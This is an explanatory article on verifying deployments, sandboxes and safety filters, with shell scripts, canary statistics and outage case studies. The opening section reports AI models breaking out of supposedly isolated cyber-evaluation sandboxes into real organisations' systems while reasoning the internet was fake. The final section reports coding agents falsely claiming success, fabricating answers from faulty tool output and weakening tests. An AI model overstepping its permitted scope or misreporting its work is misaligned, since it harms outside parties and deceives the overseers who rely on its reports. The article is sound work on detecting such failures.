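Some environments are safe only if they cannot do certain things. A staging copy of an online shop must not be able to charge real cards, and a sandbox for dangerous tests must not have a route to the internet. To check this, someone has to attempt the forbidden action from inside the environment and confirm that it fails.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests that lacked a good enough check of this kind. Anthropic was measuring the hacking skills of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments involved. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because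 of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

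Like a context called `staging`, the statement in the prompt described what the people running the test believed about the environment, and it was false. The model's own conclusions were no better as evidence. At one point Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it wasn't on the real internet, partly because the system clocks gave the year as 2026. Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but later judged that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

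The assessment also corrected the number of relevant runs. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for them, but the search missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

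Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is stronger evidence than the first count because it depended much less on guesses about where the problem might be. It still relies on Anthropic's records and on a Claude model's judgement of what Claude models did.

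Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and it follows the same practices internally. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's API.

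Before the real runs, the tester should have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way and may leave the permitted area.

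Prompts now have to define which targets and actions are in scope and state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. During the run, a monitor compares the model's actions and network traffic with the scope and ends the exercise if the model exceeds it.

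These are Anthropic's own descriptions of its measures. It reports that a review of its recent internal evaluations found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to outside systems being compromised. Such configuration errors were evidently not limited to one supplier.

An isolation check can mislead in its own way, because failure is the result it hopes for. If a script treats every error from `curl` as proof that the network is closed, it'll report a sealed sandbox on a machine where `curl` isn't installed. The script has to separate the errors:

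```
curl --silent --output /dev/null --max-time 5 https://probe.example.com/
case $? in
  0|60)   echo "NOT MET: something answered" ;;
  6|7|28) echo "No answer by this route" ;;
  *)      echo "UNKNOWN: the probe did not work" ;;
esac
```

Status 60 means that `curl` reached some server but rejected its security certificate. Statuses 6, 7 and 28 mean that it couldn't find the address, couldn't connect or ran out of time. These three could result from a closed network or from the probe website being down. The operator should run the same command from a machine with internet access, where it should return 0, and check the website's log for visits from the sandbox.

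A connection test covers only one route from one machine. A firewall may block web traffic but allow other kinds, or block IPv4 but not IPv6. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the open connection was on the machines that the model used during the exercise, so a test from the computer that launched the evaluation could have missed it.

### A safety filter that one route bypassed

A required component can also be missing from just one route. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that examine a conversation with a model, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's risk report of 14 August 2026, reports that these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic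 first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a weapon.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, explains that the setting switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. The log would therefore have shown no dangerous requests on this route, just as it would if the filters had been working and nobody had sent any.

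Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The company received an outside tip in April 2026, but it was about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

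Writing down in advance how many alerts to expect, then comparing that number with the log, might have exposed the gap much earlier. Subtracting the figures above gives 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming. The original filters would have flagged a somewhat different set, but people were deliberately sending dangerous requests month after month, so a working filter should not have left the log on that route empty.

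*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document, recommends testing a filter more directly by regularly sending it messages it should always reject, and treating it as broken if one gets through. The operator should check both that the message was blocked and that a new entry appeared in the log. The test also has to use the route being checked. Tests sent through Anthropic's public service could have succeeded for all eleven months without revealing anything about the contractor platforms.

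The commentary describes another filter, covered in the same risk report, that failed without raising an alarm. It was supposed to keep a set of research transcripts out of Anthropic's training data. Misconfigured rules let the transcripts through for several generations of models, and staff found out only while investigating odd behaviour in a new one. They could have tested the filter with little effort by adding a few marked examples to its input and searching for them in its output.

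Test messages work only on routes that somebody has listed. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a team that tested every route in that report would have missed this one. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and it thinks other such gaps are now more likely. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found a way around them rather than tricked them.

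### One old server out of eight

The same problem appears on a smaller scale whenever several servers share the work. Suppose a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests, serves eight servers, and one of them still runs the old code. If the load balancer chooses at random, an operator who opens the shop in a browser has a 7/8 chance, or 87.5 per cent, of seeing the new version and missing the old server.

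More requests help, but slowly. The probability that *m* independent requests all miss *k* old servers out of *n* is:

P(miss) = (1 − k/n)^m

If one of eight servers still runs the old version, the chance that twenty requests all miss it is (7/8)^20, or about 7 per cent. Reducing that chance to below 1 per cent takes 35 requests. If one of a hundred servers runs the old version, twenty requests miss it about 82 per cent of the time.

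The formula assumes that each request is equally likely to reach any server, regardless of earlier requests, but load balancers often don't work that way. Many send a returning visitor to the same server each time, so that a shopping basket stored there stays available. Twenty requests from one browser may then check only one server, leaving the probability of a miss at 87.5 per cent. The same can happen with a test program that keeps one network connection open. Other load balancers go through the servers in strict order, so eight requests would reach all of them if nobody else were using the site.

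It is simpler to contact each server directly. This script reads a list of addresses, requests the version from each one and compares it with the approved revision:

```
expected="4f2c9e1b..."
expected_count=8
seen=0; old=0; unknown=0

while read -r server; do
  seen=$((seen + 1))
  if got=$(curl --silent --fail --max-time 5 \
           "http://$server:8080/version"); then
    if [ "$got" != "$expected" ]; then
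      echo "$server runs $got"
      old=$((old + 1))
    fi
  else
    echo "$server gave no usable answer"
    unknown=$((unknown + 1))
  fi
done < inventory.txt

if [ "$old" -gt 0 ]; then exit 1; fi        # not met
if [ "$unknown" -gt 0 ]; then exit 2; fi    # unknown
if [ "$seen" -ne "$expected_count" ]; then exit 2; fi
exit 0                                      # met
```

A server that doesn't respond gets the verdict "unknown". It may be switched off and harmless, or it may be serving customers with old code while a firewall blocks the check. The operator can rerun the script until the deadline in the record.

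Without the count near the end, the script would return zero for an empty `inventory.txt` because it would find no mismatches. The count also catches the error that occurs when the file's last line doesn't end with a line break, which makes the shell loop skip that line and check only seven of the eight servers. The count won't catch a list that contains one server twice and leaves out another.

The `/version` page should return a value that the build process embedded in the program. A separate version file can be newer than the code beside it, as it may have been in the Octopus case. Checking files on disk can also mislead, because the old program may still be running from memory if nobody restarted it after the new one was copied to the server.

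If the list is complete, this check will always find the old server. The Knight Capital case showed that the list has to be separate from the deployment's own list. The shop's operator could combine the cloud provider's list of running machines with the load balancer's list of servers and investigate any machine that appears on only one of them.

A list of servers can also go out of date. Many cloud services use a stored template to start extra servers when traffic rises. If the template still specifies the old image, a ninth server can start with the old code after all eight have passed the check. The operator should check the template as well as the running servers, and read the list again at the end in case it changed during the check.

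## Checking that the deployed system behaves as intended

All eight servers can run the approved version of the web shop while customers still can't pay. The fault may be in the new code, or the code may clash with a database or payment service that nobody changed. To find out whether the system works, the operator has to use it and look at the result.

The table orders the usual checks by how closely they resemble real use. The quickest checks run first because they can stop a broken release within seconds.

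| Check | What it observes | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process alive | The program has started and hasn't exited | A program that is stuck or gives wrong answers | Almost nothing |
| Readiness probe | The program answers a request for a status page | Every function that the status page doesn't use | A few lines of code, and sometimes an outage if the probe is badly designed |
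| Smoke test | A handful of requests to the main functions get sensible answers | Rare faults, and data that never reaches the database | Seconds to run, plus upkeep as the product changes |
| Synthetic transaction | A test order goes in and a separate read finds it | Situations that only real customers produce | Test accounts, cleaning up, and a risk of real side effects |
| Canary release | A small share of real traffic goes to the new version, for comparison with the old one | Faults that are very rare, slow to appear or present in both versions | Harm to a few customers, and minutes to days of waiting |
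| Continued monitoring | All traffic after the release | Anything that nobody measures | Staff to answer alarms, and harm to any customer until they do |

An incident in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) shows how a badly designed health check can cause damage. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating gateways that connect customers' own networks to its cloud. The update process marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had recovered their configuration and routes, then restarted their backups. Some customers lost their connection because neither the restarted gateway nor its backup could fetch its routes. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways fell back on a stored configuration.

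A day earlier, the fault was a health check that tested too much. A service behind Azure OpenAI in Sweden restarted any instance that couldn't connect to the database. When a surge of traffic used up the available network connections, healthy instances failed the check and restarted, which left fewer instances to handle the load. Customers had trouble for almost six hours. Service recovered 18 minutes after engineers removed the database test from the check. A check that triggers a restart should therefore test only for faults that a restart can fix. A lost database connection is a reason to stop a release or call an engineer.

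A synthetic transaction should read its result back by a different route from the one that wrote it. The shop's confirmation page may only repeat what the customer typed, so the test should look for the order in the list that the warehouse uses. Artificial orders can charge real cards. A payment provider's test mode avoids this but leaves the real payment route untested. One cheap purchase with a real company card, followed by a refund, tests that route.

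For a backup, the outcome check is a restore. This script loads the shop's backup into a spare database and looks for orders:

```
set -eo pipefail
createdb shop_check
gunzip -c shop.sql.gz | psql --quiet -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 shop_check
psql -At shop_check -c "SELECT count(*), max(created_at) FROM orders"
```

Loading the empty backup from the failed login still returns zero, because an empty file contains no instruction that could fail. The last line then returns an error because the spare database has no `orders` table. With a good backup, that line prints the number of orders and the date of the newest, which the operator compares with the live shop. The restore takes time and disk space, and it creates a second copy of customers' data that needs the same protection as the original.

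### Turning an intention into a test

Suppose the new version of the shop introduces free delivery on orders over £30. Many smoke tests would pass whether or not the change had arrived:

| Observation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The basket page loads | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery charge on a £35 basket | £4 | £0 |
| Delivery charge on a £25 basket | £4 | £4 |

The £35 basket tests whether the change took effect, because an unchanged system would fail it. The £25 basket catches a mistake that makes all delivery free.

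The operator should run the £35 test before deploying and confirm that it fails. If it already passes, the test may be wrong, or somebody may have deployed the change earlier. This check takes a minute and makes a later pass much stronger evidence that the deployment worked. A moved tag, a wrong cluster or a build that never happened would leave the charge at £4, so the test would still fail, whatever the deployment command returned.

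Some changes are harder to observe. For a security patch, the test can send a harmless version of the request that the old code mishandled. For a speed improvement, the test can time the same task on both versions. If programmers have only reorganised the code, customers should see no difference, so the operator has to check the version number inside the program to confirm which version is running, and run behavioural tests to confirm that it behaves as before.

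A test of a language model should check the content of the reply instead of its exact wording. If the operator has changed the refund limit in a support assistant's instructions, they can test the change by asking about a refund between the old and new limits. The assistant may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, so one correct reply isn't enough.

### How many requests are enough

The formula for missing an old server also works for rare faults. If a fault affects 2 per cent of requests, the chance that a smoke test of 20 requests misses it is:

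0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The test would pass about two times in three. It would need 149 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the fault.

Usually the operator doesn't know the error rate and wants to know what a clean run rules out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* requests without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

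(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small, and gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. Twenty clean requests rule out only rates above about 14 per cent (the approximation gives 15). To rule out rates above 0.1 per cent, the operator needs about 3,000 clean requests. One error in 3,000 requests raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

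The requests have to resemble real use as well as be independent. If the shop fails only for customers with an apostrophe in their name, 3,000 orders from a test customer called Smith will not reveal the failure. Repeating an identical request to a language model is more informative, because the reply can vary, but it still tests only one question.

Real traffic supplies the variety, but often slowly. If a shop receives 10,000 requests an hour and sends 5 per cent of them to the new version, that version takes six hours to receive 3,000 requests. Sending 50 per cent reduces the time to 36 minutes but exposes ten times as many customers at any moment.

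### Comparing a canary release with the old version

Some requests fail even in a healthy shop, so the operator can't expect thousands to succeed in a row. A canary release therefore compares the new version with the old one under the same conditions. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, calls the part of the service running the new version the canary and the rest the control.

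The chapter uses a sample application with an adjustable fault. When the new version fails 20 per cent of its requests and receives 5 per cent of the traffic, the service's overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Splitting the errors by version makes the fault obvious, so the monitoring system has to record which version handled each request.

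Running both versions at the same time also matters, because an operator who replaces everything on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's may be measuring the difference between weekday and weekend customers. The comparison can also include data from before the release. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the metric is errors per hour, half of the measured hour comes from before the canary started.

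Google recommends choosing perhaps a dozen metrics at most, starting with those that reflect user problems, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is less suitable for a web shop because it can rise without harming anyone. The comparison also needs some absolute limits, because the canary and the control often share a database. If the new version overloads it, both can get worse while the difference between them stays small.

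*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's own tool for these comparisons, which was then checking hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. The tool compared measurements from the canary and control groups and required at least five minutes of data. It was designed to detect whether the canary was meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either was healthy.

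A current tool that many readers could use is Argo Rollouts, which replaces containers gradually on Kubernetes. In one example in Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the tool sends 20 per cent of traffic to the new version, waits five minutes and measures the share of requests that succeeded. The condition for continuing is:

```
successCondition: result[0] >= 0.95
```

The query behind this number selects requests by the name of the service and not by version. If that name covers both versions, the sample has the weakness that Google warns about. Suppose the old version makes no errors and the new one fails a fifth of its requests:

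0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% = 96%

The release passes and the rollout continues. Anyone adapting the example should restrict the query to the canary's requests and compare the result with that of the same query for the control.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that during a canary release of a machine-learning model, the incoming data may be changing, and the same change may have corrupted the new model. For example, a fraud detector retrained on an unusual holiday week could beat the old one until the holiday ends. A side-by-side comparison during the holiday wouldn't expose this, so the test should include data from ordinary weeks.

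### How long to wait

A check can run too early and report a failure that isn't there. A test order may be missing from the first read and present in the next, because the database's copies haven't agreed yet. The check should keep reading until the order appears or a deadline passes:

```
deadline=$((SECONDS + 60))
while :; do
  got=$(curl --silent --fail --max-time 5 "$shop/orders/count?ref=$ref")
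  case "$got" in
    1)      verdict="met"; break ;;
    [0-9]*) verdict="not met" ;;
    *)      verdict="unknown" ;;
  esac
  [ "$SECONDS" -ge "$deadline" ] && break
  sleep 2
done
echo "$verdict"
```

The script requires exactly one order with the test's reference, so a duplicate also counts as "not met". The operator can set the deadline by measuring the usual delay on a healthy system and allowing several times as long.

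Repeating a check until it passes is suitable only for a result that needs time to appear. If a page fails half of its requests, a test that allows three attempts and stops at the first success will pass 87.5 per cent of the time. If behaviour must be reliable, the check should require several successes in a row and limit the total number of failures. Argo Rollouts has a setting for each.

The opposite mistake is to stop checking before a fault has appeared. A system can run out of memory after two days, and a monthly invoice job may not run for weeks. In the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, the fault appeared much sooner, but still too late for the staged rollout to catch it.

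Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service, receives internet traffic at more than 200 sites and passes it to customers' applications. Microsoft sent each change to a customer's settings through test sites first, then progressively larger groups, with a health check at every stage. The process usually took five to ten minutes. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a sequence of changes across two versions of the management software produced settings that the servers couldn't handle safely.

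Each server loaded the new settings, started using them and reported success. It then cleared the old settings from memory, and a bug in that cleanup caused a crash. By then, every health check had passed and the faulty settings had spread worldwide. The system had also saved them as the "last known good" configuration, the copy it would use for recovery. Because the crash hit the process that controlled each server, recovery meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

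Microsoft has since added stages and longer waits between them. It also changed the servers so that they finish all processing before they report success, and Tiwari and colleagues say that incompatible settings now show up within 10 seconds at each stage. Changing the servers is the more dependable repair, because a longer wait works only if somebody has guessed the delay correctly. Anyone writing a deployment check can ask what work the system still has to do after it sends a success signal.

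Some faults produce no such signal. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, recounts Anthropic's explanation for weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, including an instruction to be less verbose that made the code worse. The company had tested for several weeks and found no regression in its chosen evaluations. Watching error rates for a few hours would probably have missed the problem too, because a web server doesn't record a response as an error when the code in it is bad. Continued monitoring of such a product has to include reviewing samples of its work and users' complaints.

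### Why "unknown" has to be a possible verdict

The monitoring system may fail during a deployment, or the canary may receive too few requests to judge the release. If a check can report only "met" or "not met", its author has to count missing data as one or the other. If missing data counts as "met", the check approves every release while monitoring is down, but if it counts as "not met", the check rejects good releases and staff soon learn to override it.

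Google's canary service could return NONE when it couldn't reach a verdict. Argo Rollouts calls the equivalent result "Inconclusive" and pauses the rollout so that a person can decide. But the author of the check has to set this up. The documentation includes this condition as an example of how to accept an empty result:

```
successCondition: len(result) == 0 || result[0] >= 0.95
```

The part before `||` is true when the monitoring system returns no data, so the release passes. This may be reasonable, for example for a service that nobody uses at night. For a busy shop, a sudden absence of requests more likely means that something has broken.

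Argo Rollouts can also record a success without evidence at the end of a rollout. If a background analysis is still running when the rollout finishes, the tool stops it and records a success unless the failures have already exceeded their limit. By that rule, an analysis that hasn't yet taken any measurements succeeds. The operator should therefore require a minimum number of measurements before the last stage.

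An "unknown" verdict should include its cause and the time of the last usable observation, such as "No answer from server 3 since 14:12", so that whoever decides what to do next has somewhere to start.

### Testing the check itself

Many pipelines run their outcome checks as programs, which brings back the original problem. Google Cloud's *Verify your deployment* explains that its deployment service, Cloud Deploy, runs a test container after each deployment and takes the result from the container's exit code. The page illustrates the syntax with this command:

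```
echo "This command ran!"
```

A pipeline with this check would approve any deployment. Skaffold, a related tool for building and deploying containers, has a "simple health check" in *Verify* that downloads the front page of google.com, so it tests the internet connection and not the deployed application. One of the Argo Rollouts examples measures the share of requests that fail and accepts any value up to 0.95, so it would approve a deployment that failed 19 requests out of 20. All three checks are only samples, but people copy them, and their green results look convincing.

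The way to find such mistakes is to give the check a deployment that is known to be bad. For the web shop, the operator could try five cases in staging:

| What the operator deploys | Verdict the check should give |
|---|---|
| The new version, working normally | Met |
| The old version | Not met |
| The new version with a fault that fails 20% of requests | Not met |
| The new version without access to its database | Not met |
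| The new version, with the check's own network access blocked | Unknown |

A check that always passes gets four of these tests wrong, and one that always fails wrongly rejects the healthy version. To catch the fault that affects 20 per cent of requests, the check must send enough of them, since five independent requests would all succeed about a third of the time. The operator should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the check or the system it covers.

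The whole path needs testing, including the response to a failed check. In Skaffold's example, changing the test address from google.com to one that doesn't exist makes the tool return 1. This confirms that Skaffold reports a test's failure, but it doesn't help with choosing the test, because google.com would still load if the shop were down. A trial can also settle unclear documentation. According to one part of the Argo page, a rollout with a failure limit of 3 stops after three failed measurements, but another part defines the limit as the number of failures allowed, which would mean stopping at the fourth.

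On 19 July 2024, a pre-release check at the security company CrowdStrike failed to catch a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows machines. The company's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows and regularly receives files of new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields to match, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. The validator that examined each new file before release worked as if the machines would supply all 21, so it approved a file that needed the last one. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list, which caused the crash.

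Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules contained a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read the value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard, so their success didn't show whether a rule that needed the value would work.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Loading a file with a specific value in field 21 into the real software would have crashed a test machine, even if nobody suspected that field. CrowdStrike now tests every field of every rule type with a specific value, and it tests each new set of rules before release. It has also started releasing these files in stages.

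Past incidents are another source of bad examples. At Meta, engineers can run a proposed check against 30 days of stored measurements to see which real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. This takes less effort than breaking a deployment on purpose, but it covers only faults that have already happened and that appear in the measurements.

### Slower releases and false alarms

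Engineers often object that checks like these delay releases and stop good ones. They do cause delays. After the October outage, Microsoft lengthened the time a settings change takes to reach all of Azure Front Door from between five and ten minutes to about 45. That may well be a problem for a customer who urgently needs to block an attack. Microsoft planned to shorten the time again by having a separate process on each server try out new settings before the processes that serve customers load them.

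KL and colleagues report that false alarms also led engineers at Meta to stop investigating the checks that often raised them. Common causes of these alarms were limits set too tightly and canaries with too little traffic. Meta responded by measuring each check's record, improving the default checks and letting engineers test changes on past data. Over a year, the false positive rate across the company fell from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

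The paper doesn't define that rate. If it means that 2.7 per cent of all alarms are false, engineers can trust nearly every alarm. If it means that the checks stop 2.7 per cent of healthy releases, most alarms could be false. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 releases are bad and the checks catch them all, they would also stop about 27 of the 990 good ones. The review of 500 failures suggests that Meta means the share of alarms. The improvement is large in either case, but the paper gives no figures for how much faster releases became.

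*Gandalf* (2020) gives clearer figures for an older Microsoft system. It reports that 92.4 per cent of the system's alarms about one class of Azure updates were correct, and that the system missed no update that caused a serious outage in Azure's computing service. paddo reports that the payments company Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those deployments, but Stripe hasn't said how many of the 1,100 were healthy, so we can't tell how often it reversed a deployment by mistake.

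Evidence for the benefit is weaker, because nobody sees the outages that a check prevents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovič and Beyer say that Google's service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that teams without it had noticeably more of them. Those teams may have differed in other ways, and both estimates come from people who worked with the tools.

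The same Google account describes staff who dismissed a correct warning and released a broken version. The service learned from past releases what was normal, so repeated attempts to release a dangerous change could eventually make it stop flagging that change. Its developers responded by adding plain-language explanations of why a release had failed. At Meta, documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours improved more poor checks than several quarters of work on dashboards.

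## Checking what an AI agent says it has done

An AI agent adds one more report to those a deployment already produces, its own written account of the job. If the agent runs inside a pipeline, it also has an exit status, because it is a program like any other. Here the shell starts Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard and deploys the shop if the agent returns zero:

```
claude -p "Fix the failing checkout test" && ./deploy.sh
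```

Anthropic documents that Claude Code exits with 0 on success and with a nonzero code when the run fails, for instance because it has no login details. Google's *Headless mode reference* lists more codes for Gemini CLI: 1 for a general error, 42 for invalid input and 53 for exceeding the turn limit. All these codes describe failures of the run, not mistakes in the agent's work. An agent told to fix a shop's checkout test might edit the wrong file, write "The checkout test now passes" and stop. Its run has finished normally, so a script that deploys on exit code 0 would probably deploy the shop.

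Running the test between the two commands gives better evidence than the agent's message:

```
claude -p "Fix the failing checkout test" &&
  ./checkout-test.sh && ./deploy.sh
```

A coding agent can usually edit any file in the project, and weakening a test is often the quickest way to make it pass. The pipeline should therefore run a copy of the test that the agent can't change.

When a run fails partway, Claude Code prints the error message where its answer would normally appear. A script that saves this output without checking the exit status will record the error as the agent's report.

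### How often agents claim success falsely

A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent changes flights, handles returns or fixes phone problems for a customer played by another language model. The benchmark compares the final state of the system with the state the task should have produced, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

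The agents failed 1,730 of the runs. Advani sorted these by the agent's last message, counting wording such as "successfully" as a claim of success and "I'm unable to" as an admission of failure.

| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

An operator sees the agents' claims of success without knowing which runs failed, so the share of those claims that are false is the more useful number. In the airline and retail tasks together, agents falsely claimed success in about 600 of 5,826 runs. If they also claimed success in every run that succeeded, about 12 per cent of their claims of success were false.

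In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently, which may be why false claims were so rare there. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The telecom tasks produced only 15 false claims and differ from the other tasks in other ways.

False successes made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that it argued the action should have worked instead of checking the database, which would have shown whether it did. Sorting the failures by phrases seems fairly reliable, since human labels agreed with it in 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200. However, about a fifth of all failures fitted both groups or neither, so the true shares may be higher.

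Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use personal apps, and found false success in 75.8 per cent of the failures where the agent had recorded an explicit verdict. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation or older, so that figure is mainly of historical interest. False successes tended to come from runs in which the agent had only read data before reporting that it was finished, and that warning sign is still useful. If a task requires a change and the log contains no attempt to make one, the claim of success is false, and a short script can detect that.

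Newer models still make false claims, at least when they control robots. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as building a house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9 per cent. Overall, 26 per cent of Claude Code's completion claims and 22 per cent of Codex's were false.

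These rates may not carry over to office work, because a robot can miss its target by a distance that its camera barely shows, while a refund either exists or doesn't. But the agents often had evidence that their claims were false and didn't use it. In a follow-up on 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh model the last images the agent had received. It recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. Codex had made 92 per cent of its false claims without looking again.

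*CodeActionBench* (2026), also a robot benchmark, has lower rates of false claims. Its agents are told to finish by calling a function with a written report and a separate true-or-false claim of success. Across three configurations, the published counts imply false claims in 3 of 20, 13 of 38 and 11 of 41 failed attempts. Many of the other failed attempts ended with no claim, some because the agent ran out of budget. The two benchmarks differ too much to show whether the separate field makes agents more honest, but the field does let a program compare the claim with the outcome without interpreting prose.

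The best evidence for ordinary software work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the agents' own records. Of these reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Some of the errors were small, such as a wrong count of files. The developers had chosen to log their work on public projects, so they may not be typical.

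In many of the errors, an agent had a real result but claimed more than it showed. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the health result was for an older revision, and the new build hadn't started. Another agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a different branch from the one under review, and reported "Done". A third ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean".

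Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the mistake. In half of these cases, the user had to send three or more further messages to sort out the problem. Every case began with a user noticing something wrong, so the collection excludes mistakes that nobody caught.

### How a bad tool result becomes a confident answer

An agent's report can be false even if the agent describes what it saw correctly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by deliberately breaking the agents' tools. Each of their 30 tasks required several steps with files, databases or a web service, and had a known answer. When the agent made a particular call, the test software interfered, for example by denying access or returning only some of the data. In every task the agent could still get the answer some other way.

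The results cover 2,100 runs with four agents. The table shows three of the nine faults.

| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Nonzero exit status | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

"Fabricated" here means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, a file read returned only half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The arithmetic was right, and the agent's records contained no error message.

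Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data and builds an answer on it, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for those that retried once or not at all. The fault that caused the most fabrication gave the agent no reason to retry.

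A further experiment kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the broken call returned. Fabrication occurred in 35 per cent of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 20 per cent when it returned a valid but empty result and 16 per cent when it returned an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the returned content itself affects how often agents fabricate.

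Telling the agents to be honest helped only when they had detected that something was wrong. An instruction never to invent a value lowered the fabrication rate after a permission error from 15 to 6 per cent, but with partial data the rate was 38 per cent without the instruction and 40 per cent with it. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate across all faults from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent.

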